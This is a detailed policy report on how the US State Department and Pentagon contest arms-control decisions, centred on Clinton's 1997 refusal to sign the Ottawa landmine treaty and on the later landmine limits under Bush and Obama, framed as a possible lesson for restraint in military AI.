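# How Often the State Department Has Prevailed over the Pentagon on Arms Control, and What That Suggests for AI Safety

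## Who argues for arms control inside the US government, and who decides?

Arms control is the practice of limiting weapons by international agreement. The legal definition in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, which covers foreign relations, includes measures from inspection to elimination and applies to "armaments of all kinds". American presidents since the early Cold War have negotiated limits on nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons, and their own officials have regularly disagreed about how much to give up. Diplomats and arms-control specialists, mostly in or near the State Department, have argued for some of these limits. Officials at the Defense Department (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) have often wanted to keep the weapons. Some people who want restraint in the military use of artificial intelligence hope that the State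 Department will act as a brake. How realistic that hope is depends partly on the process through which the two departments argue.

The State Department has a large formal role in arms control, but none of its officials can order the Pentagon to give up a weapon. Title 22 of the U.S. Code gives the secretary of state "primary responsibility" for preparing and conducting American participation in all international arms-control negotiations. The secretary also prepares advice on arms-control policy for the president. An under secretary for arms control and international security does most of this work, with bureaus of negotiators, lawyers and technical experts.

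### The agency that used to do this

President Kennedy created a separate agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), in 1961, and for 38 years it did much of the government's arms control work. He kept it out of the State Department because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper*, the foreign service cared more about relations with individual countries than about alternatives to the arms race. As a compromise, ACDA reported to both the president and the secretary of state.

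The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was small, with about 250 employees at the end, according to Government Executive's *Federal agency disappears into the night* (1999), but it did unglamorous work that nobody else wanted. From 1990 to 1997, Stephen Ledogar was ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the nuclear test ban. In an interview published by ADST (2016), an oral-history archive for American diplomats, he recalled that all of his budget came through ACDA, and that other agencies had opinions on the substance but no interest in paying for the delegation.

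Independence also gave ACDA a route around the secretary of state. Dean Rust, who spent some 25 years at the agency, told ADST that its director sat beside the secretaries of state and defense when an arms-control question reached the top, and by law could go directly to the president. Directors seldom did so against the secretary of state's wishes, but the option mattered because the State Department, like the Pentagon, could stand in the way. The Arms Control Association credits ACDA with continuing to pursue the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s "despite frequent State Department reservations". The association mourned the agency's loss and may favour it, but its essay also concedes that under Reagan ACDA's directors opposed arms control about as often as they advocated it.

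ACDA became part of the State Department on 1 April 1999. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from the mid-1990s, had pushed for the merger, which the Clinton administration had resisted since 1993. The administration gave way in 1997, when it needed Helms to let the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty banning those weapons, reach the Senate floor. Rust and Ledogar both describe the merger as part of the deal, and Government Executive (1998) reported the same trade when Clinton signed the reorganisation into law. According to the Arms Control Association, Clinton's two secretaries of state had wanted to absorb the agency anyway, which made the concession easy.

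John Holum, ACDA's last director, presented the merger deal as a way to keep the agency's voice. In a briefing reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Absorption of ACDA Into State Department* (1999), Holum said that the under secretary would also be a senior adviser to the president, would keep attending top-level meetings, and could disagree there with the secretary of state. The under secretary could also communicate "directly with the President through the Secretary." Rust, who helped plan the merger, was blunter about the loss, saying that if the secretary of state sides with a regional bureau against the arms-control bureau, "the issue is then dead." But the merger also made desk officers more responsive, and those who had ignored calls from ACDA now answered their new colleagues. Rust thought an independent agency was better, but that it mattered more whether the administration wanted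 arms control at all.

In 2005, Condoleezza Rice combined the State Department's arms control and nonproliferation bureaus (Boese, *State Department Announces Reorganization*). The Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* counted four reshuffles between the late 1990s and the plan that Secretary of State Marco Rubio put forward in 2025. Rubio's plan created a single Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose subjects include malicious uses of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the changes could strengthen the under secretary's influence inside the department, but that questions about money and staff remained open.

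An arms control office argues for limits only when the person running it wants them. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (DiNanno, 2026) that New START, the treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had stopped serving the national interest before it expired in February 2026.

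### The Pentagon's two voices, and the laboratories

Two groups represent the Pentagon, and they do not always agree. One is the civilian appointees in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, who are led on these questions by an under secretary for policy and work for a politician chosen by the president. The other is the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made up of eight senior officers: a chairman, a vice chairman, and the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the law on the armed forces, the chairman commands no troops. His power comes from being the principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defense. When another chief submits a dissenting opinion, the chairman must present it with his own advice.

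The Energy Department is a third party to decisions about nuclear weapons because it, rather than the Pentagon, owns the laboratories that design American warheads (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia). A president considering a ban on nuclear tests needs the laboratories' scientists to say whether the warheads will still work without testing, whereas a decision about landmines doesn't require their advice. The energy secretary has been a statutory member of the National Security Council since 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*.

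### From working group to president

The National Security Council (NSC) is formally a committee of the president and a few cabinet members. Its White House staff run the interagency process, the meetings where departments agree on a common position or refer their disagreement to more senior officials.

Suppose State's negotiators want to accept a ban and the Pentagon objects. Under the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council* (1993), the directive that Clinton issued on the day he took office, the argument would begin in a working group at roughly assistant-secretary level. State normally chaired the groups on foreign policy and Defense those on defence, but the NSC staff chaired those on arms control. If the group deadlocked, the question moved to the Deputies Committee, under the deputy national security adviser, and then to the Principals Committee, where the national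 security adviser presided over the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The president decided anything they could not settle.

The Pentagon had two members on the Deputies Committee, its under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. State had one, the under secretary for political affairs, who oversaw the regional bureaus, rather than the under secretary for arms control. Diplomats were better represented on the Principals Committee, where the ambassador to the United Nations also had a seat. ACDA was a member of neither committee and attended by invitation.

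A declassified memo of Friday, 13 October 1995, from the Clinton Library's *CTB, October-December 1995*, shows how the lowest level of decision-making worked. Robert Bell, the NSC's senior director for defense policy and arms control, sent three draft papers on the nuclear test ban to five people: Lynn Davis at State, Ashton Carter at Defense, Charles Curtis at Energy, Wesley Clark for the Joint Chiefs, and Holum at ACDA. Bell planned to send two of the papers to Davis late that afternoon, and she was due to give them to a Russian official, Georgy Mamedov, in London on Sunday. He asked anyone with "last minute comments or concerns" to contact him or his colleague Steve Andreasen immediately, which in effect meant that anyone who didn't reply was taken to agree.

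One of the papers was a joint statement for Clinton and Boris Yeltsin in favour of a "zero yield" treaty, meaning one that forbids any nuclear explosion, however small. Another listed fields for scientific cooperation with Russia. The last limited that cooperation to unclassified subjects, barred joint work from starting before the treaty was signed, and excluded anything that applied directly to weapons design. The Energy Department would lead the talks. A joint task force from Energy and the civilian side of the Pentagon would vet each proposal and report to the working group by 17 November.

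The memo is a very good example of routine practice but a poor example of a dispute, because Clinton had settled the zero-yield question in August and the departments were now deciding how to work within his decision. The Pentagon received two copies, one for its civilian officials and one for the Joint Chiefs. The arms-control side also received two, one at State and one at ACDA. After 1999 there was no separate arms-control agency to receive a copy.

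On paper, disputes between agencies still move up through a series of committees to the president. Under the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), NSC staff chair the lowest committees, and the principals must reach consensus, which means every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains. A single formal objection sends the matter to the full council, which the president chairs. The secretaries of state, defense and energy vote, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs attends as a non-voting adviser. The secretary of state or the secretary of defense can therefore force a dispute up to the president by objecting.

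Practice may have drifted somewhat from this. ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) described a pared-back NSC and decisions on Iran that bypassed structured planning between departments. In September 2026 Trump made Rubio his permanent national security adviser while Rubio stayed on as secretary of state. Henry Kissinger is the only other person to have held both posts at once (Martinez, 2026, *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*). The secretary of state now sets the agenda and decides who attends the meetings in which his own department argues its case, which gives Rubio an unusually strong procedural advantage for whatever policy he favors.

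### What each side brings to the argument

Even with equal votes, the Pentagon has an advantage over the State Department because it owns the weapons and therefore has most of the facts about how they perform and what commanders would do without them. Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires agencies preparing budgets for nuclear arms, or for other large weapons programmes, to give the secretary of state "full and timely access" to detailed information. Congress probably would not have needed to write that rule if the State Department already had the data. The military also tends to make the judgements about military need. When Clinton announced a landmine policy in 1996, he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to report every year on whether the armed forces still needed the mines.

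That detail comes from *Influence and Outcome* (Chester, 1999), a master's thesis by an Army officer, who concluded that such policymaking "is not a fair fight among equals". Chester mainly meant that campaigners outside the government could not match the officials inside it. The remark also applies to the departments, but less well, because State's officials take part in the meetings.

The military can also take its views directly to Congress. Under the U.S. Code, any member of the Joint Chiefs may make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department after informing the secretary of defense, and doesn't need the secretary's permission. A general can tell a Senate committee that, in his professional judgement, a treaty is dangerous, whereas a diplomat who testifies is there to defend the administration's policy. Presidents know this, so the chiefs' objections can shape a decision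 long before any hearing.

In October 2025, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, and his deputy issued a memo requiring prior approval for all official contact with Congress, explicitly including contact by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Department of War, 2025). The services and commands had previously managed their own contacts, Breaking Defense reported. The memo preserves any statutory right to communicate with Congress, so the chiefs keep theirs, but a chief who used it now would probably be taking a bigger career risk.

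Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 are present. The U.S. Code also bars any action that would "obligate" the country to limit its forces in a militarily significant way, except through a treaty or new legislation. A president can still restrict the armed forces through his own policy or sign a nonbinding declaration without the Senate, but a successor can undo either just as easily.

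The State Department's advantages are that it does the drafting and knows what foreign governments will sign. Clinton's August 1995 letter to Yeltsin, sent as a State Department cable and now in the Clinton Library file, shows why this matters. Russia wanted the treaty to permit small nuclear explosions. Clinton replied that states without nuclear weapons would see this as discriminatory and "would refuse to sign such a treaty". Generals cannot easily rebut a claim like that, because it concerns other governments rather than weapons. But it carries weight only with a president who wants the treaty, since one who is content to have no agreement can ignore what the allies would accept.

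The letter also mentioned safeguards, the usual term for programmes, money or exit rights a president promises the military and the laboratories so that they will accept a treaty. Here they included a programme to maintain the warheads without testing and the right to withdraw if the supreme national interest required it.

### What counts as prevailing

A department prevails in one of these disputes when the president adopts its position over another department's documented objection. Without evidence of an objection, every treaty would look like a State Department victory, including those the Pentagon supported. Proof that the winning department's arguments changed the president's mind is rarely available, so the definition does not require it.

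Four outcomes follow:

- Won: the president adopts the stricter limit over the Pentagon's objection. Safeguards do not spoil a win if the limit itself stays whole.
- Partly won: the president adopts a limit, but with an exception, a delay or a narrower scope that the Pentagon wanted.
- Lost: officials argue for a limit and the president sides with the Pentagon.
- No real dispute: the record contains no serious disagreement, perhaps because State Department officials shared the Pentagon's view or defended it abroad.

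When a president overrules the Joint Chiefs in favor of arms control, the arms-control side has prevailed inside the executive branch, even if the president then loses in the Senate or a successor reverses the policy. Where the Pentagon's civilian officials and the chiefs disagree, this report attributes the objection to whichever of them made it.

Any count on this basis overrepresents open disputes. When deputies reach a compromise, the president may have nothing to decide, and a diplomat who expects to lose may never put the proposal on paper. Leaving out these unwritten proposals probably hides more State Department defeats than victories.

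## Why did the United States refuse the landmine treaty in 1997?

In September 1997 Bill Clinton refused to sign the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, although in September 1994 he had become the first American president to call for their elimination. An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive, buried or scattered on the ground, that goes off when a person steps on it or comes close. The Joint Chiefs wanted extra time before the ban applied in Korea and an exemption for one kind of anti-tank weapon. Clinton would not sign without both, and the treaty allowed no exceptions.

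The arms-control side therefore lost, but the dispute did not simply pit State against the Pentagon. Some State Department officials disliked the treaty and the way Canada had pushed it through. Some of the bluntest arguments for a ban came from a serving Pentagon official and from retired generals.

### Calling for a ban while defending American mines

The goal of eliminating mines entered American policy through the US mission to the United Nations. Karl Inderfurth, who worked there under Ambassador Madeleine Albright, told ADST that he and Albright visited Cambodia and Somalia in July 1993 and read in their briefing papers that one in every 236 Cambodians was a landmine victim. The mission began sponsoring UN resolutions against mines and tried to strengthen the text each year. The 1994 version called for "eventual elimination", and Inderfurth said it took a great deal of work to get that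 phrase through the National Security Council system. Clinton used it in his speech to the General Assembly on 26 September 1994. He proposed an agreement to reduce the number and availability of mines as a first step, but set no date for eliminating them.

Four months later the State Department published *Hidden Killers*, the administration's first substantial report on the subject. Secretary of State Warren Christopher introduced it by calling mines weapons of mass destruction in slow motion, a phrase he took from the campaigners. But according to Chester, *Hidden Killers* blamed the problem on "indiscriminate use" by others and said the United States "sets the standard for responsible use of munitions".

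The argument rested on a distinction between "dumb" mines, which stay live until something sets them off, possibly decades after the war, and "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. American smart mines did so after four hours to 15 days. Army rules required soldiers to fence, mark and record the fields of dumb mines they laid by hand, and mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to be smart. The department reasoned that few civilians would be hurt if all armies did the same, so a ban on American mines would do little to protect a farmer in Angola. It even belittled the export moratorium won by Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who led the effort in Congress, as having "little if any practical impact".

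State's negotiators held the same position abroad. The main forum was a review of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members set rules by consensus. At its sessions in 1995 and 1996, the American delegation asked for mines that ordinary detectors could find, self-destruct devices on scattered mines, and rules that covered civil wars. It got most of this. It did not ask for a ban, and Chester concludes that State never conceded more in these talks than Defense would allow.

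The military opposed even limited restrictions at home. In the summer of 1995 General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to members of the House opposing Leahy's proposed moratorium on American use of the mines. Congress passed a one-year moratorium anyway, to start in 1999, and Clinton signed it. Leahy later gave up the moratorium in exchange for a larger concession.

### 1996: the chiefs reconsider, then settle on Korea

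In March 1996 Albright came back from Angola and sent a confidential letter to Clinton, Defense Secretary William Perry and Shalikashvili. She warned that existing policy would do little to eliminate mines within their lifetimes. Her seat on the Principals Committee let her press the point without waiting for Christopher to take it up. A supporter of the ban leaked the letter to the *New York Times*.

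Clinton reportedly wrote "I agree with you" in the margin, next to the words "we must get rid of these". The evidence is third-hand. According to Chester, Albright told Bobby Muller, the Vietnam veteran who led the American campaign, about the note, and a *Washington Post* columnist printed the story. The note is consistent with what Clinton said in public, but it did not commit him to anything.

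Shalikashvili ordered a review of the military's opposition to a ban, and for a few weeks the outcome looked uncertain. A senior Pentagon official quoted him as "inclined to eliminate all anti-personnel landmines". But two of the other chiefs, Dennis Reimer of the Army and Charles Krulak of the Marine Corps, reportedly fought hardest in a closed meeting to keep some mines, if only for the border between the two Koreas. The Korea exception seems to have started there, as the minimum the ground forces would accept.

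Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran and the second-ranking official in the Pentagon's office for special operations, went much further in public. He told the *New York Times* that antipersonnel mines belonged in the same category as chemical weapons, which have military uses but had been outlawed by governments because of what they do to people. His office wanted an immediate ban on both smart and dumb mines, with very limited exceptions. Even he would have exempted the Korean border. The article appeared on 17 March, and on 17 April the Pentagon told Connolly to pack his belongings and leave by five o'clock. One senior defense official would say only that he was going "because of policy disagreements".

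Between those two dates, on 3 April, a group of retired generals and admirals published an open letter to Clinton in the same newspaper. Chester counts 14 signatories, while other accounts give 15. They included David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War. The letter was a campaign document drafted by the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, but the signatures gave Clinton military backing that no diplomat could have supplied. The officers called a ban "militarily responsible" and said that antipersonnel mines were not essential given the other weapons in the arsenal. They also assured Clinton that a ban would not affect anti-tank mines, which turned out to be wrong for American anti-tank mines.

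Shalikashvili answered the next day in the *Washington Post*. He said he wanted the civilian deaths to stop as much as anyone, but "I don't get paid to just look at it from that aspect." He also had to think about soldiers who might die on a future battlefield for lack of protective mines.

The policy then went through several drafts. Under a draft that leaked in April, the United States would give up all antipersonnel mines, but only in 2010, and until then would keep exceptions for Korea, the Persian Gulf and combat search and rescue. By 10 May the 2010 date had been dropped. The policy that Clinton announced on 16 May also dropped the exceptions for the Gulf and rescue missions. The military would stop using dumb mines at once and destroy them by the end of 1999, except for those needed in Korea and for training. It could keep using smart mines anywhere until an international ban took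 effect, and Clinton promised to pursue one.

This was a limited concession. The campaigners counted about 14 million American mines, including 10 million smart ones. The policy kept the smart mines and set aside a million dumb ones for Korea, so it disposed of roughly a fifth of the stock. The Pentagon didn't much mind losing them. Its review found so little concern, outside Korea and to a lesser extent the Gulf, that one official said, "Clearly mines are not a critical part of our arsenal any longer." Leahy called the policy the Pentagon's old one under a new name. He stayed away from the announcement, as did at least one of the retired officers who had signed the letter.

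### Two negotiations at once

Canada had lost patience with the CCW, where any one country could hold up the rest. It invited sympathetic governments to a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, and the United States attended. *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process* draws on Kirkey's interviews with negotiators from State, Defense, ACDA and the National Security Council. One State Department participant told Kirkey that their concern before the meeting was to keep any declaration non-binding, and that a fixed deadline would be "wholly artificial".

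At the end of the conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, set a deadline without warning, announcing that the treaty would be ready for signature in December 1997. The Wilson Center's *Global Land Mine Elimination and the Ottawa Convention*, an account of a talk by Kirkey, reports that officials at both State and Defense resented the surprise. State Department officials in particular felt that Canada had undermined the trust between the two governments.

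In January 1997 Clinton chose to negotiate a landmine ban at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek a Ban on Land Mines* described this as a middle course between a State Department eager to reduce the deaths and a Pentagon reluctant to give up the weapon. Robert Bell of the National Security Council staff defended the choice on the grounds that the conference included Russia and China, and that a treaty without the big producers would do nothing about the mines causing the harm.

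That is a reasonable argument, but the conference worked by consensus, so Russia or China could block a ban by declining to discuss it. Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* pointed out that big powers sometimes join treaties late. China and France joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty almost 25 years after it opened for signature. The middle course suited the Pentagon better than it suited State, because American forces could keep their smart mines while the talks went on.

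The classified order behind the decision, the White House's *Antipersonnel Landmines (APL)* (1997), also known as Presidential Decision Directive 54, shows that officials had some doubts of their own. Under the order, the United States would make its export moratorium permanent and cap its stockpile at the current level, neither of which required the military to give up any of its mines. American diplomats were to speak well of the "Ottawa process" and not discourage other governments from joining it. If the Geneva talks had made little progress by late June, senior officials would reconsider the decision. One option was to work with the Canadians to reshape their treaty so that the United States could sign only the export ban and the cap.

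The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva made almost no progress. By late June it had only appointed an Australian ambassador, John Campbell, to consult members about whether to hold negotiations. The appointment required the Syrian delegate to leave the room, because Syria wanted the conference to take up nuclear disarmament at the same time. That same week, 97 governments, including 13 of NATO's 16 members, signed a declaration in Brussels committing to finish the Canadian-backed treaty by December.

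Even ACDA defended the Geneva route to the end. On 31 July its deputy director, Ralph Earle, told the conference that more than half of its members had stayed out of the Brussels declaration, and that many of them had security concerns that could be taken into account in Geneva, "including our own". Two weeks later Campbell said the conference would not take up landmines until the outcome of the Ottawa process was clear.

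On 18 August, the administration announced that it would take part after all in the final round of the Ottawa negotiations, due to open in Oslo on 1 September.

### What the United States asked for in Oslo

By then other governments had nearly finished the text. It banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of all antipersonnel mines, smart or dumb, and barred any country from joining with reservations. Changing it required two thirds of the delegations. The American requests, as Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, listed them, included:

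- an exception for mines on the Korean peninsula;
- a new definition of an antipersonnel mine that would spare certain American anti-tank systems;
- a delay, either until most producers and users had ratified the treaty or by putting off parts of it for nine years;
- stronger verification, which had little to do with the Pentagon's objections and which few other countries supported.

The definition was the most technical of these demands and possibly the hardest to settle. Enemy soldiers can walk up to an anti-tank mine and remove it, because a person's weight won't set it off. Many countries prevent this by fitting the mine with an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tampers with it, and the draft treaty expressly allowed that. The American "mixed systems" instead scattered small antipersonnel mines around the anti-tank ones. The smaller mines did much the same job as an anti-handling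 device, but they counted as antipersonnel mines under the treaty. Clinton complained that the anti-tank exception "is written in such a way that doesn't cover ours".

The Pentagon also worried that the treaty's definition of a mine was too broad. An earlier draft had covered mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person, but that word had since been removed. Defense officials told reporters in July that a legal study had found that the new definition covered 35 weapon systems, including some bombs and missiles, rather than the expected four or five types of landmine. Campaigners wanted the word removed because it would let a government keep a mine by calling it something else. One of them noted that Britain had reclassified one model as a "runway denial mine".

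The Independent reported that Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton during the talks to ask him to drop the American objections. On 16 September the US delegation asked for 24 more hours to find votes. The next day its leader, Eric Newsom, announced that he had not found them, and the conference approved the draft (RFE/RL 1997). Eighty-nine countries adopted the treaty. Their negotiators did not want to create a loophole that others would use, and they thought it unfair to let a rich country keep expensive smart mines while poor countries gave up cheap ones. Axworthy told reporters, "We were not prepared to pay any price" for the American signature (Salon 1997).

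Clinton explained his refusal the same day in his *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). He described the American position as two requests, one for an adequate transition period, including in Korea, and one concerning anti-tank mines. The United States had earlier sought a permanent exception for Korea and now asked only for more time there. He thanked Defense Secretary William Cohen, Shalikashvili and the vice chairman, Joseph Ralston, and said that the Joint Chiefs had changed their position "not once but 3 times" to help reach a text he could sign. Albright, whose earlier letter had led to much of this, was with him as secretary of state.

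### How strong was the military case?

Supporters of keeping mines in Korea argued that they would slow a North Korean invasion, giving the defenders time to bring up other weapons and reinforcements. Seoul is 27 miles from the border, and North Korea had about a million troops, facing the South Korean army and 37,000 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* quoted a Pentagon spokesman as saying, "Land mines don't stop troops; all they do is slow them down." Perry had predicted in 1996 that without the mines a war would kill thousands more soldiers and tens of thousands of civilians. Clinton said the minefields along the border were not part of the humanitarian problem because nobody lived in them.

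The Pentagon relied on self-destructing "smart" mines for other wars, and it too had the support of retired commanders. On 21 July 1997 a group that included John Vessey, another former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Alexander Haig, a former secretary of state, wrote to oppose a bill by Leahy and the Republican senator Chuck Hagel. The bill would have ended new deployments of antipersonnel mines from 2000. According to *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land*, a report from the Defense Department's news service, DVIDS, the group cited studies suggesting that American and allied casualties might rise by as much as 35 percent without self-destructing mines.

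The critics replied that same month with the Army's own records. Two campaigning groups published findings from 15 volumes on mine warfare that the Army had compiled in 1972. Human Rights Watch's *Retired Generals Renew Call for Total Antipersonnel Mine Ban* summarised the findings. Mines had caused a third of all US Army casualties in Vietnam, and by 1969 ninety percent of the components in the mines used against American troops there were American-made. The enemy had dug up 10,000 of the 30,000 mines in one minefield in Vietnam. In Korea, US forces had lost 100,000 of the 120,000 mines in a single shipment. American defensive minefields had injured or killed more US soldiers in the Korean War than the enemy's mines had, partly because troops retreated through unmarked American fields.

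These records damage the case for dumb mines, which the Pentagon wanted to keep in Korea. They are much weaker evidence against smart mines, because an enemy gains little by digging up a mine that is due to destroy itself in 48 hours. The Korean War comparison also concerns a small share of the losses. Chester attributes 1.65 percent of the Americans killed in that war and 3.32 percent of the wounded to mines of every origin. The better evidence on Korea is probably the testimony of James Hollingsworth, who had commanded US forces there in the 1970s and still wanted a ban. But retired generals disagreed, so a president who wanted to be cautious could find a respected one to agree with.

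Officials also gave different accounts of where the Korean mines were. Clinton spoke of mines in carefully marked fields along the border. Pentagon officials told the Los Angeles Times that the American mines were in warehouses nearby, and that troops would lay them only if an invasion looked imminent. Both accounts can be true if the mines in the ground belonged to South Korea. The location mattered because the draft treaty circulated that summer gave countries ten years to clear mines already in the ground but only three to destroy their stocks. The nine years that Washington wanted were close to the limit for minefields, but not to the limit for stocks. Chrétien seems to have seen a possible compromise in this. A Clinton Library transcript (1997) of a telephone call on 22 October shows him talking about ten years for Korea and about how his officials read the treaty. Clinton still named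 two obstacles: "Korea and the definition of anti-tank land mines."

Military need therefore explains part of the refusal, because it explains why the chiefs wanted time in Korea. But the mines may have been replaceable, since Clinton in the same speech ordered the Pentagon to find substitutes for Korea by 2006 and to stop using smart mines everywhere else by 2003. No deadline would have solved the problem of the mixed systems, though. Clinton said he could never agree to go without the most effective anti-tank device available, given the fighting he expected over the next 20 to 30 years. So even if Oslo had granted the nine years, he would probably still have refused.

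### Could Clinton have overruled the chiefs?

Clinton plainly didn't want to overrule the military. Shortly before the 1996 announcement, Muller's organisation paid $60,000 for a table at a White House fundraising dinner, which got Muller and General Jones ten minutes with the president. Muller said afterwards that Clinton had said he supported a ban but worried about a rupture with the military. The *Washington Post* reported that Clinton's advisers feared another fight like the one over gay service members that had marred his first months in office. Clinton had avoided service in Vietnam, and his opponent that autumn was Bob Dole, a wounded veteran of the Second World War.

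The election can't fully explain the refusal, because Clinton made the same choice ten months after winning it. Time reported that he pressed the Pentagon hard to accept the treaty in 1997, when the death of Princess Diana, who had campaigned against mines, had brought the subject more attention than ever. Clinton acknowledged that the Joint Chiefs had shifted their position, but they still did not accept the treaty's text. A retired four-star general told the magazine that Clinton "couldn't take on the Chiefs."

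The Senate gave the chiefs a second source of leverage over Clinton. *Time* thought that senators would never ratify the treaty against the advice of the country's top commanders, and the level of support for the Leahy-Hagel bill supports that judgment. Its 59 sponsors were a majority of the Senate but eight short of the two thirds needed for ratification. The bill also exempted Korea, so its sponsors had not promised to vote for a treaty without that exemption. If Clinton had signed over the chiefs' objections, he would have taken all the political damage and quite possibly failed to get the treaty ratified.

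This explanation is hard to separate from the military one, because Clinton's main source of advice on whether the army needed mines was the same group of officers whose opposition he feared. Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who favoured a ban, was the obvious person to offer a competing view. Clinton made him a personal adviser on landmines, but announced the appointment in the speech rejecting the treaty.

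### What State Department officials thought of the treaty

Chester argues that campaigners failed in 1996 because State and Defense stood together and left them no division to exploit. He is right about the official positions, as *Hidden Killers* and the CCW proposals show. But he passes quickly over the evidence in his own chronology, including Albright's letter, and his account covers almost nothing after May 1996. The division was easier to see a year later. The day after the refusal, the Los Angeles Times reported that some State Department and White House officials had argued that it was folly to oppose the treaty, and that the human and political harm was too great whatever the military concerns.

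The diplomats' recollections, collected by ADST, differ a good deal. Inderfurth had worked to eliminate landmines since 1993. He led the American delegation to the signing ceremony in Ottawa, where he had to tell the other delegates that his country felt very much part of the process but could not sign. He blamed the military's reservations for the outcome, but also thought that "We actually got ahead of ourselves" by promising more at the UN than Washington could deliver.

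Alan Blinken, the ambassador to Belgium, thought the Belgians were in a sense right about mines. When the Belgian foreign minister complained about the American position, Blinken offered to sign the treaty on the spot if Belgium would replace the 37,000 American troops in Korea with as many of its own, which ended the meeting.

Robert Beecroft, who became a senior official in State's political-military bureau in 1998, was hostile to the treaty and the campaign for it. He was defending the refusal after the fact. He said that the campaigning groups "tended to be anti-American", that Korea was none of their business, and that the treaty had never taken a mine out of the ground.

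These feelings, together with anger at Axworthy's deadline, have led some observers to suggest that Washington refused because it disliked the Ottawa process itself. Kirkey raises this possibility alongside the charge that the Pentagon would not give up a weapon it valued, and he finds that political and military considerations combined. The timing suggests that dislike of the process contributed by delaying American involvement. It helped keep American diplomats in Geneva for the first eight months of 1997, waiting on a conference that could not agree to start, while other governments wrote the treaty. The United States still went to Oslo, but its diplomats had less than three weeks to find a two-thirds majority for changes to an almost finished text. The two points on which Clinton refused were both military.

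An earlier start might have produced a better definition for the mixed systems, where the American complaint about unequal treatment had some merit. I doubt it would have won a Korea exception. The campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams, had said in June that no government should get concessions that undermined the treaty, and most of the countries at the talks had come because they agreed with her.

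### The promise to sign by 2006

The following spring, the arms-control side won a conditional promise that the United States would sign. Congress had passed a one-year moratorium on using mines over Shalikashvili's objections. It was due to start in February 1999, and the administration wanted it dropped. Leahy agreed in return for the promise, which Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, made in a letter to him on 15 May 1998. The United States would sign the Ottawa treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found "suitable alternatives" to its antipersonnel mines and its mixed systems. Leahy said there was "no longer any doubt that we will sign". Leklem (1998), in *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First*, noted that the administration had never before offered to search aggressively for a replacement for the mixed systems.

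Presidential Decision Directive 64 turned Berger's letter into policy. The directive was classified, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Humanitarian Demining* set out the terms from the letter. The military would stop using antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and aim to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. It would also look for ways to replace the antipersonnel mines in mixed systems or do without those systems. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, the 2003 deadline did not cover mixed systems, so the military could keep scattering antipersonnel mines after that date if they were packed with anti-tank mines.

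Leahy gave up a moratorium that was already law in exchange for a pledge that depended on the Pentagon developing an alternative to landmines. The pledge was not due until 2006, when a later president would be free to drop it.

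## How long did later limits on American landmines last?

Barack Obama and Joe Biden each barred American forces from using antipersonnel mines outside Korea. Donald Trump cancelled both limits, Obama's after a little over five years and Biden's after about three and a half. The Pentagon accepted a separate ban on mines that stay live indefinitely, which took effect in 2011 and has remained in force under every president since. Landmines are therefore a fairly good case for studying how long limits last and whether their legal form or the Pentagon's consent matters more.

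### Bush drops the promise to sign

Clinton's conditional promise to sign the Ottawa treaty by 2006 lasted until 27 February 2004, when the George W. Bush administration rejected both the treaty and the goal of ever joining it. The administration also promised to stop using "persistent" mines, the new official term for dumb ones, by the end of 2010. This went further than Clinton's policy because it covered anti-vehicle mines and made no lasting exception for Korea. The military kept its smart mines and could use them anywhere.

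It isn't clear which department drove the 2004 change, but State helped present it to the public. The State Department's *U.S. Landmine Policy*, a web page from its weapons removal office, called the policy "a significant departure from past approaches" that protected both soldiers and civilians. No objection from State has surfaced, so 2004 doesn't count as a real dispute. The Pentagon gave up its crudest mines but kept the ones it wanted. Landmine Monitor's *United States*, part of a regular survey by campaigners, quotes a March 2012 statement in which the government confirmed that it had ended all use of persistent mines on 1 January 2011.

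### What the two departments said in 2014

State's first public position under Obama, which its spokesman Ian Kelly gave reporters on 24 November 2009, was that the Bush policy would stay. According to a campaigners' statement carried by Common Dreams (2009), a fierce outcry followed, including from Leahy. About a week later the American delegation to a treaty conference in Colombia reversed Kelly's position and announced that Obama had ordered a comprehensive review.

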